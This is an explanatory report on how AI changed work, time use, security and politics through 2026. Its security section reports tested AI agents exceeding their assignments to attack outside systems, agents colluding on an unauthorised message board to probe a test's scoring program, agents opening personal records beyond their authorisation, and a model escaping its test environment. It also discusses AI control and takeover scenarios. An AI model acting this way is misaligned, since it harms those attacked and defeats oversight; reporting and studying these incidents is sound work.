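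Even on Binder's assumptions, households would see physical goods become more expensive before they became cheaper, because he expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and building work. Families might pay more for a car or a new roof years before they could buy a useful robot.

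## What has changed in work and the use of time

If AI is already changing daily life, the change should appear in office work long before it appears in housework or construction, because using AI at a desk doesn't require building a factory first. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers can look for the change in company surveys, payroll records and time diaries.

### Many users, little use

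Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, about a tenth of the world's population. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of them whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the answers by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share saying yes rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October.

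The share of American businesses using AI has grown by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace, half would be using it by late 2029. That would be much faster than electric motors spread through factories, but the comparison is biased in AI's favor because a business counts as a user if one employee has asked a chatbot one question.

Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption quite well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. The actual share six months later was about 21 to 25 percent. So far there is no sign of the sudden rise in adoption that would follow if AI had begun to remove the barriers to its use.

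The measured share of companies using AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and in September 2025 about 12 percent of companies with 250 or more employees said yes. By February 2026, when the question covered every business function, about 30 percent said yes (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Much of the use was probably in marketing, administration and other supporting work. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question. The share saying yes was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25 percent in the second, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

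Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI.

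These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the main Census figure counts a three-person plumbing business as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026. It also finds that some employees use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it.

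Most of this use is shallow. Among firms with AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In a separate question about workers' tasks, the most common uses were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two thirds of users use AI only to help people with tasks, not to replace them, and only 2 percent of firms report that AI has reduced their workforce. Firms that use AI in more functions are more likely to report such cuts, so the low figure may partly reflect how little most firms do with it.

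The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If an executive used that time to do work that once took three hours, the saving would be 1.5 hours, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. That saving might not show up in the company's results if the executive spent it in a longer meeting. This makes it less surprising that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Some firms may also be in the early part of a productivity J-curve, paying for changes that have yet to bring a return.

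Many small businesses also use AI without having reorganised their work around it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had taken part in its American small business programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84 percent reported no change in their workforce, 6 percent had cut staff because of AI and 5 percent had added staff. Owners who join a business training programme are probably keener on new tools than most, so the 86 percent is a poor guide to small businesses in general. The 15 percent is more informative, because even these owners have mostly not rebuilt their work around AI.

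AI use can stay widespread but shallow for years, until companies decide who checks the output and what employees should do with the time they save.

### Software, the fastest case

Programmers took up AI earlier than almost anyone else, and their tools record nearly everything they do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output, measured in pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main code. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

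The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent at the level of use reached by April.

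Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. That is plausible, since in one of their analyses the gain rose from about 50 percent three months after adoption to nearly 100 percent after nine. But heavy users may also have been people whose output was about to rise anyway.

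The new pull requests seem to have been substantive, since they were larger than before and a bigger share added features or fixed bugs. People worked somewhat more, but that was not the main reason output rose. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The tools had made coding faster, and the company had used the gain to produce more code.

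Output gains depended more on the age of the code than on the age of the staff. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference. Electric motors similarly helped least in factories laid out for steam.

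The setting was about as favourable as possible for a study. The company put no limit on what developers spent on AI, and average monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Even so, a measure that counts code changes regardless of their value took ten months to double.

### Where the gain goes between code and customer

At the company He and colleagues studied, total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded largely by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals with no comment.

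The company thus eased the bottleneck by handing the checking to the same kind of machine that had caused the backlog, much as Aschenbrenner's argument predicts. The quality of the code does not seem to have collapsed so far, since developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But the study has no data on outages, security holes or how hard the code will be to maintain, the problems a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss. A hospital or an aircraft manufacturer would need more evidence than this before handing over its checks.

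In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. The table gives their estimates for a developer who adopts all three generations of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

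| What they counted | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A developer who used to make 100 commits and ten releases a year would now make 280 commits and 13 releases, or about 22 commits per release instead of ten. Some of these commits may improve the program, but someone still has to decide what it should do, test it and judge when it is ready.

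Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to weak links. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. At that value, if coding were half the cost of making software, unlimited free code would raise output by only about 26 percent. This calculation simplifies their multi-stage model, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

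The last loss occurs among customers. Demirer and colleagues studied new programs in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, especially in Apple's store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones. The data don't show which, but either way the typical phone owner has noticed no change.

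The study covers mostly public code and leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, where an improvement could save staff time without reaching an app store. The matched comparison is also not an experiment, so the results could be affected by people's tendency to adopt a new tool when they are about to start a big project. A check on coding tools without AI helps to rule this out.

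Across all programmers, including those who hardly use AI, the gain may be smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) draws on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent. Much of the AI's code evidently replaced code people would have written anyway.

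### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use its records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up, and compare employment trends between more and less exposed occupations. They find no sign of widespread job losses.

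Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Relative to where each group started, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than in the others, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations have seen no comparable change.

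The 19 percent figure compares two groups, and it could overstate the number of jobs lost. If a graduate takes a job in a care home because no software company will hire her, employment is lower in the exposed group and higher in the other. Her choice widens the gap twice, even though she has a job.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the new results, adds detail on how the gap opened. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on knowledge learned through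 practice. One would expect this pattern if AI were good at tasks that rely on written knowledge.

Critics objected to the study as soon as the first version appeared, as Fortune (2026) reports. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the weaker hiring to AI. A review from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that find weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, but these studies date its start to 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and companies could hardly have reorganised their hiring around it before then. Interest rates had already risen sharply by then, and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had merely returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.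 The gap also remains when they leave out technology companies.

Remote work is another possible cause. Most jobs a language model can help with are done on a screen, so people can also do them from home. A manager who sees the team twice a week may prefer to hire someone who already knows the work, because a beginner learns by sitting next to a colleague. That would hurt young applicants and spare experienced ones even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they adjust for how suitable each occupation is for remote work. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why the decline depends on whether people use AI to replace a task or to assist with it. Still, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work overlap so much that a statistical adjustment may not fully separate their effects.

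The Stanford team is cautious about its result. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it was visible before AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they account for whether each firm was growing or shrinking overall, the results point in the same direction but depend more on how they set up the calculation. The evidence is consistent with AI having made it harder for young people to start certain careers. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

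### The labour market as a whole

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American workforce, and only some of them have jobs exposed to AI, so even a large effect on them would barely change national employment. National figures can only show whether AI has displaced people on a much larger scale.

US employment figures suggest that demand for workers hasn't collapsed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* attributes this combination to a smaller supply of workers, caused by retirements and the Trump administration's immigration policy. The economy now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with population growth, compared with more than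 150,000 in 2024. New claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in over 57 years, and there were slightly more job openings than unemployed people.

IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, that hourly pay had risen by 3 percent before inflation, and that the average working week was unchanged at 34.4 hours. The 4 percent unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by about a million in a year, but the number of people outside it who wanted a job had fallen too. Mass replacement of workers would have produced the opposite on almost every one of these measures.

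Young people are doing much worse than these averages suggest. The Straits Times describes them as virtually locked out of the labour market, and it lists uncertainty, some of it about AI, among the reasons companies are leaving jobs unfilled. An employer who expects AI to do a job in two years may decide not to hire anyone for it today, so hiring can fall even if the AI never arrives.

Employment has changed more in some sectors than overall. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Banks and insurers are among the heaviest users of AI, but finance also depends on interest rates and the housing market, and it is impossible to tell from payroll totals which of these caused the losses. Employment in information and in professional services, the other two sectors where large firms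 use AI most, changed little in November. Manufacturing has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and makers of semiconductors and other electronic components were still hiring in November, probably helped by spending on AI.

Any effect on national productivity is probably small so far. Jones and Tonetti estimate that software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. If 30 percent more releases meant 30 percent more value, which is a generous assumption when nobody is using the extra apps, national output would be 0.6 percent higher after several years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or slightly under half a percentage point a year. That is between Acemoglu's very low forecast and Aghion and Bunel's higher one. The executives expect about half of the gain to come from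 producing more and half from employing fewer people.

### How people spend the day

Each year, interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask thousands of people to list everything they did the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. the next morning. They spoke to about 6,100 people for the latest edition (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026). It covers 2025, so it can be used to test Altman's prediction that people would mostly spend that year as they had spent 2024. The table compares the survey's averages for the two years.

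| Activity | Hours a day, 2024 | Hours a day, 2025 | Change in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work, by employed people on days they worked | 7.60 | 7.66 | +4 |
| Housework, cooking and other household activities | 2.01 | 1.99 | −1 |
| Looking after children in the household, by their parents | 1.45 | 1.36 | −5 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.07 | 5.16 | +5 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.24 | 1.21 | −2 |
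| Sleep | 9.04 | 9.03 | −1 |

Altman was right about 2025. No activity changed by more than about five minutes a day, and with a sample of this size, changes that small could be due to chance. The survey also has no diaries for October and early November, because a government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks.

Americans spent 37 minutes a day playing games or using a computer for leisure in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015, while socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35. Those aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half on games and computers. Television remained by far the largest leisure activity, at 2.6 hours a day. An advertising trade body calculates that video has taken more than half of all leisure time for four years in a row (PPC Land, 2026).

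None of these changes can be traced to AI. Most of the decade had passed before chatbots were in common use, and smartphones, streaming and the pandemic all affected how people spent their leisure. AI recommendation systems choose much of what people watch and read, and may well keep them watching longer, but the diaries can't show this because they record what people did, not which technology they used. An hour spent writing a report with ChatGPT is recorded as work, as it would be without ChatGPT, and time spent talking to a chatbot for company would probably be recorded as computer use.

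The survey would show a substantial increase in free time due to AI, and so far it hasn't shown one. The programmers studied by He and colleagues, who had some of the best tools available, worked slightly more days and more evenings. Housework hours were also unlikely to change, because few robots can do housework. The 2026 diaries will not be published until the middle of 2027, so nobody can yet check whether this autumn's much stronger systems have changed how people spend their days.

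### Whose working life is already different

Programmers have seen the clearest change. In April 2026, about 90 percent of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were labeled as written by AI, up from almost none at the start of 2025. The people who submitted them had largely moved from writing code to describing what they wanted and checking the result. Managers increased their output by about 86 percent after adopting the tools, more than any other group, probably because many had written little code before and could now produce some between meetings. Most of these people still had the same job title, and their working hours would look ordinary in a time diary.

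People in their early twenties who trained for occupations exposed to AI may have missed out on job offers. This leaves less trace than redundancies, because employers don't have to announce that they are hiring fewer people. The payroll data don't show whether those who missed out found other work, stayed in education or moved back in with their parents. A slow start can reduce a person's earnings for years, so AI could still affect this group long after hiring recovers.

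Experienced workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs, and some are in greater demand. Work outside offices has changed much less. Kent Applied finds that nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' surgeries and other outpatient services. Where care homes do use AI to write up notes, staff still wash and lift the patients.

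## Security and politics in 2026

A care home whose staff never use AI still relies on email, bank transfers and payroll software, all of which other people's use of AI can disrupt. So AI may well change security and politics before it changes how most people work, shop or run a household.

### Why an attack needs no adoption

Customers can refuse a new product, but once a criminal group has a better tool, every organisation it can reach is exposed, including those that have banned AI from their offices.

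Shared suppliers spread the damage further. Business Standard reports that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1 percent of Windows computers, yet disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies worldwide. That was an accident, but an attacker who broke into a similar supplier could reach as many people.

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still apply to defenders. When a software company fixes a flaw, every organisation that uses the program has to test and install the fix, and a railway or power company can't simply switch off its systems to do so. Attackers don't have to follow such procedures. Slow diffusion helps keep jobs and habits stable, but it also leaves basic services exposed to attack for longer.

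A state that gains a military or intelligence advantage, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, weakens its rivals' position even if nobody in either country changes their habits.

### What AI agents did

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how AI models behave in simulated networks. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, attacked systems outside its assignment through a supplier in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The tests involved no real systems and the public version of Astra has filters, so the figures show what the model can do without them.

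In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, again without the usual safeguards. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

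The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Washington Post article, argues that people were responsible even here, because researchers told the models to find and exploit flaws and failed to foresee how they would do it. This reasonably describes the cause, but it is little comfort to the victims. India's computer emergency team has described cases in which AI agents under evaluation exceeded their authorisation and opened business records containing personal information. According to Business Standard, the organisations hadn't noticed, and the incidents became known only because the AI companies disclosed them.

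Humans were behind most of this autumn's attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns about a free program that directs AI agents through several stages of a break-in. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing, and criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August. It lets people with little expertise attack many targets at once, and some break-ins took less than three hours.

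The FBI issued the warning on Friday 13 November, but many people first saw it the following Tuesday, when the bureau's Dallas office posted it on X. By then the United States was having a series of outages, so the warning looked like a response to them. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence connecting the two.

The FBI's account of the damage has also changed. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The original text also said that a break-in at a backup provider "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, makes a much smaller claim, mentioning only attempted sign-ins.

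ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with models from several companies. In the attackers' copies that researchers examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. These models are much less capable than the systems that solved the Riemann hypothesis. Attackers could cause serious trouble with cheap models that were already on sale, so this change in security did not depend on superhuman science.

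Switzerland has some of the best-documented cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency had confirmed five attacks by AI agents by late November, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications, and two of those three succeeded. Nobody reported a major disruption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, which mostly exploit old weaknesses such as missing or default passwords.

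### How large the increase was

Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and security firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that most of them saw 30 to 100 percent more attacks in October than a year earlier or than in other months of 2026. Some had to turn victims away. The Israeli firm Sygnia refused as many requests for help on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Attackers told one American company that tried to pay a ransom to wait because they were too busy.

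In the same survey, Rapid7 counted 41 percent more attacks but no more critical incidents than before. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours. The firms sell protection or insurance against attacks, so they benefit when customers are worried. Their figures show a clear rise in attempted attacks and in work for defenders, but provide much weaker evidence of a rise in serious harm.

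The largest theft of the autumn, about $6.3 billion taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, may have had nothing to do with AI. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and that Binance first suspected a compromised engineer's laptop before finding further breaches. Neither the FBI's account nor Binance's mentions AI. LB.ua lists the theft as an example of "Black October", a name specialists gave the month because AI attack tools had become freely available. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) mentions AI only as a general worry among observers. TraderTraitor had already stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

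Binance's customers couldn't withdraw money for about three days. The company promised to cover the loss and had replaced about 95 percent of the stolen assets by 2 November, so most customers seem to have kept their savings.

### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures hit services that millions of people use. They affected Microsoft's office software, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, the National Security Agency (NSA), and several banks, including JPMorgan's consumer bank, Chase. Many people suspected an attack. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that if this was a coincidence, it was the biggest in history. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also rejected the idea that it was a coincidence.

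American officials saw no evidence that the failures were connected or that attacks had caused them. According to Digi24's *De ce tot pică internetul*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the country was under a systemic attack, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no sign of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Most of the published explanations are ordinary. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* offers another explanation for the failures at the banks and the NSA, which is that they were installing many patches in quick succession to fix flaws that AI had found.

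| Service | What happened | Published explanation | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, from 12 November | Some organisations had no email for about 24 hours | Server faults, with no sign of malicious activity | None established |
| FAA, 13 November | Flights stopped nationwide for hours | Faulty networking equipment | None established |
| Chase and other banks, 16 November | Customers had trouble with banking services | Security patches, according to the Cato Institute | Indirect, if this is right |
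| NSA, 17 November | Internal systems failed | Scheduled maintenance, according to the NSA; security patches, according to the Cato Institute | Indirect, if the Cato Institute is right |

Enikos lists JPMorgan among the organisations that hackers had recently attacked, but that doesn't show that an attack caused the outage. On the Monday of that week, hackers did put malicious code into the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom, by exploiting a flaw in a service that all of them used.

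TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* also says that hurried updates probably caused many of the outages. This is plausible, because AI could make a bank less reliable without attacking it, by finding more flaws that need updates. If one update in a thousand causes an outage, a bank that installs 500 a year can expect one outage every two years. If AI finds so many flaws that the bank has to install 5,000 updates a year, it can expect five outages a year, before counting any mistakes it makes by rushing.

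In October, AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and several European governments took sites offline while they dealt with it. Less than a month later, AI found another in Java, which many large companies use. The Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of AI, concludes that these discoveries prevented worse outages. It may be right, though nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. If most of the flaws are in old code, the extra outages should become rarer as organisations repair it. But AI could keep adding new flaws if it writes code faster than people can review it.

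### What people noticed

Staff in British hospitals and doctors' surgeries lost access to email and to systems for sharing patient information, and some went back to pen and paper. IndiGo and Air India reported problems with their email support. Travellers in the United States waited for grounded planes. In France, Belgium, Romania and elsewhere, food worth millions of euros was thrown away because of attacks on refrigeration systems. Digi24 reports that Iran was blamed for those attacks, but doesn't say whether AI played a part.

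People's fears seem to have changed more than their daily lives. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity specialist, received hundreds of messages from people asking whether the world was ending. The British government advised households to store water, food and batteries. But flights resumed, Microsoft's email came back after about a day, and most people went to work as usual.

The evidence is not enough to show whether the reliability of basic services is declining faster than in earlier decades. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was at least as widespread as any of the November outages, and one bad week doesn't establish a trend. But the increase in attacks began only in about September, so reliability is the measure most likely to look different in a year.

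### How bad 2027 could be

For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity, including enthusiasts and critics of AI. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive attacks on business and critical infrastructure over the next 18 months. In the best case anyone described, people would regularly lose access to a bank or to air travel for a day, often because a repair had gone wrong. Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, invests on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. If that risk stayed the same for three years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 70 percent.

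The leaders talk to one another and mostly spoke privately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independent forecasts would be. Some run companies that would profit from more spending on security. The leaders also did not explain how likely the worst outcomes are.

Many specialists think the danger from AI hacking is real but overstated. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed several of them after Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objects to the assumption that AI that can hack many things could control everything. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the warning isn't credible because Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would stay in place or escape the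 police.

Computing power is another obstacle. An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked devices, costs its owner almost nothing to run, but AI agents need a model and powerful chips. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that the provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, while an attacker who uses a free model has to pay for the computing. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of a frontier model, one of the most capable models, copying itself and running on the open internet, because such models run only on supercomputers in data centres.

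These objections are persuasive against a takeover of the whole internet, but much less so against frequent disruption. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. They wouldn't need to control the internet or to run anywhere for long. The specialists were also speaking in September, before the surge that Reuters found in October. Their main advice, to limit what agents may do and to monitor them, still looks sound, but the AI companies can apply it only to their own systems, not to the many copies of ARTEX that other people have.

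### What governments did

Governments reacted within weeks. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Reuters and Axios reported that China describes the arrangement differently, calling it simply an AI dialogue. If agents from an American test had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would have had hours to decide whether the US government had ordered it. The incident channel could help in such a case if Beijing believed what the United States told it.

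Four days later, Trump and six technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that decides to go faster faces no legal penalty under it. The auditor could still expose problems earlier, including ones a company would prefer to ignore.

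The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads, and replaced its national cyber director with Kirsten Davies, formerly the Pentagon's chief information officer. VandeHei and Allen write that the government is short of staff and expertise in AI, and that the new force assesses reports of possible breaches almost daily. Politics has changed faster than office work or housework, but so far the change consists mostly of meetings, appointments and promises that few households would notice.

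### Pauses and limits as a brake on science

Measures against these dangers could slow the research. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its newest models, Axios reported. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them escaped from its test environment and reached the internet (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

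Pausing training delays the next model, but researchers can keep making discoveries with the current one. The Riemann proof came while AI companies were already talking about slowing down. Anthropic has now postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. The delay will hardly affect mathematics this winter, since Claude will remain available, but it will have an effect later, when a stronger model arrives at least six weeks late.

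The effect of a six-week delay depends on the field. If AI did ten years of research in one year, as Altman imagines, the delay would postpone discoveries that would previously have taken more than a year to make. But a drug that needs ten years of trials would reach patients only six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

On 30 November, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be close. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If each model takes 90 days to build and then helps build the next, the wait stretches the cycle to 104 days, and the company completes about three and a half generations a year instead of four. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. Amodei had previously called for 60 days, which would allow at most six generations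 a year however fast the building became. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly now, but would slow it much more if AI began to improve itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants it slowed.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit (2026) summarises its two principles. First, superintelligence should be limited in how much smarter than people it may become, though society could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond human understanding. The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says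 models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computing to calculate, but it is an incomplete guide to scientific ability. OpenAI could have run twice as many agents on the Navier–Stokes equations without changing the model's perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still do much more science by buying more chips.

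The proposal allows superhuman science up to a point, since Altman and Brockman also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. If the limits worked, they would make his two predictions easier to reconcile, because research could speed up while people kept control of the systems doing it. But OpenAI admits it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, so voluntary limits are likely to last only as long as every leading company accepts them. Amodei also wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. A law could bind every company in a country, but not developers abroad.

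The Cato Institute objects that slowing frontier research would hurt defenders, who need better tools than their attackers. The FBI's findings give the objection some force, because pausing work at OpenAI and Anthropic would not remove the cheap models that attackers already use. The objection is weaker as an argument against every pause, because defenders can keep using the strongest existing models while companies delay the next, and better security at those companies makes their models harder to steal.

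### Power behind an unchanged street

The boldest version of the argument about politics is that a lead in AI research could give one state or company decisive power while daily life looks the same. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario from which VandeHei and Allen took their title, describes something close to this. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research and releases only its weaker systems to the public. In one of the two endings, a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up controlling the most powerful AI in the world.

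AI that can do research can also improve AI, so the leading company could start to advance faster than the rest. It could benefit from its best system without selling it. A government with access to the system could use it to break into rivals' networks, analyse intelligence or design weapons, even if no household used it. Rivals might not understand how far behind they were until it was too late to respond.

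A short lead can matter a great deal in this argument. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B when AI makes A's research ten times faster. B gets the same speedup six months later, but by then A has done five years' worth of research at the old pace.

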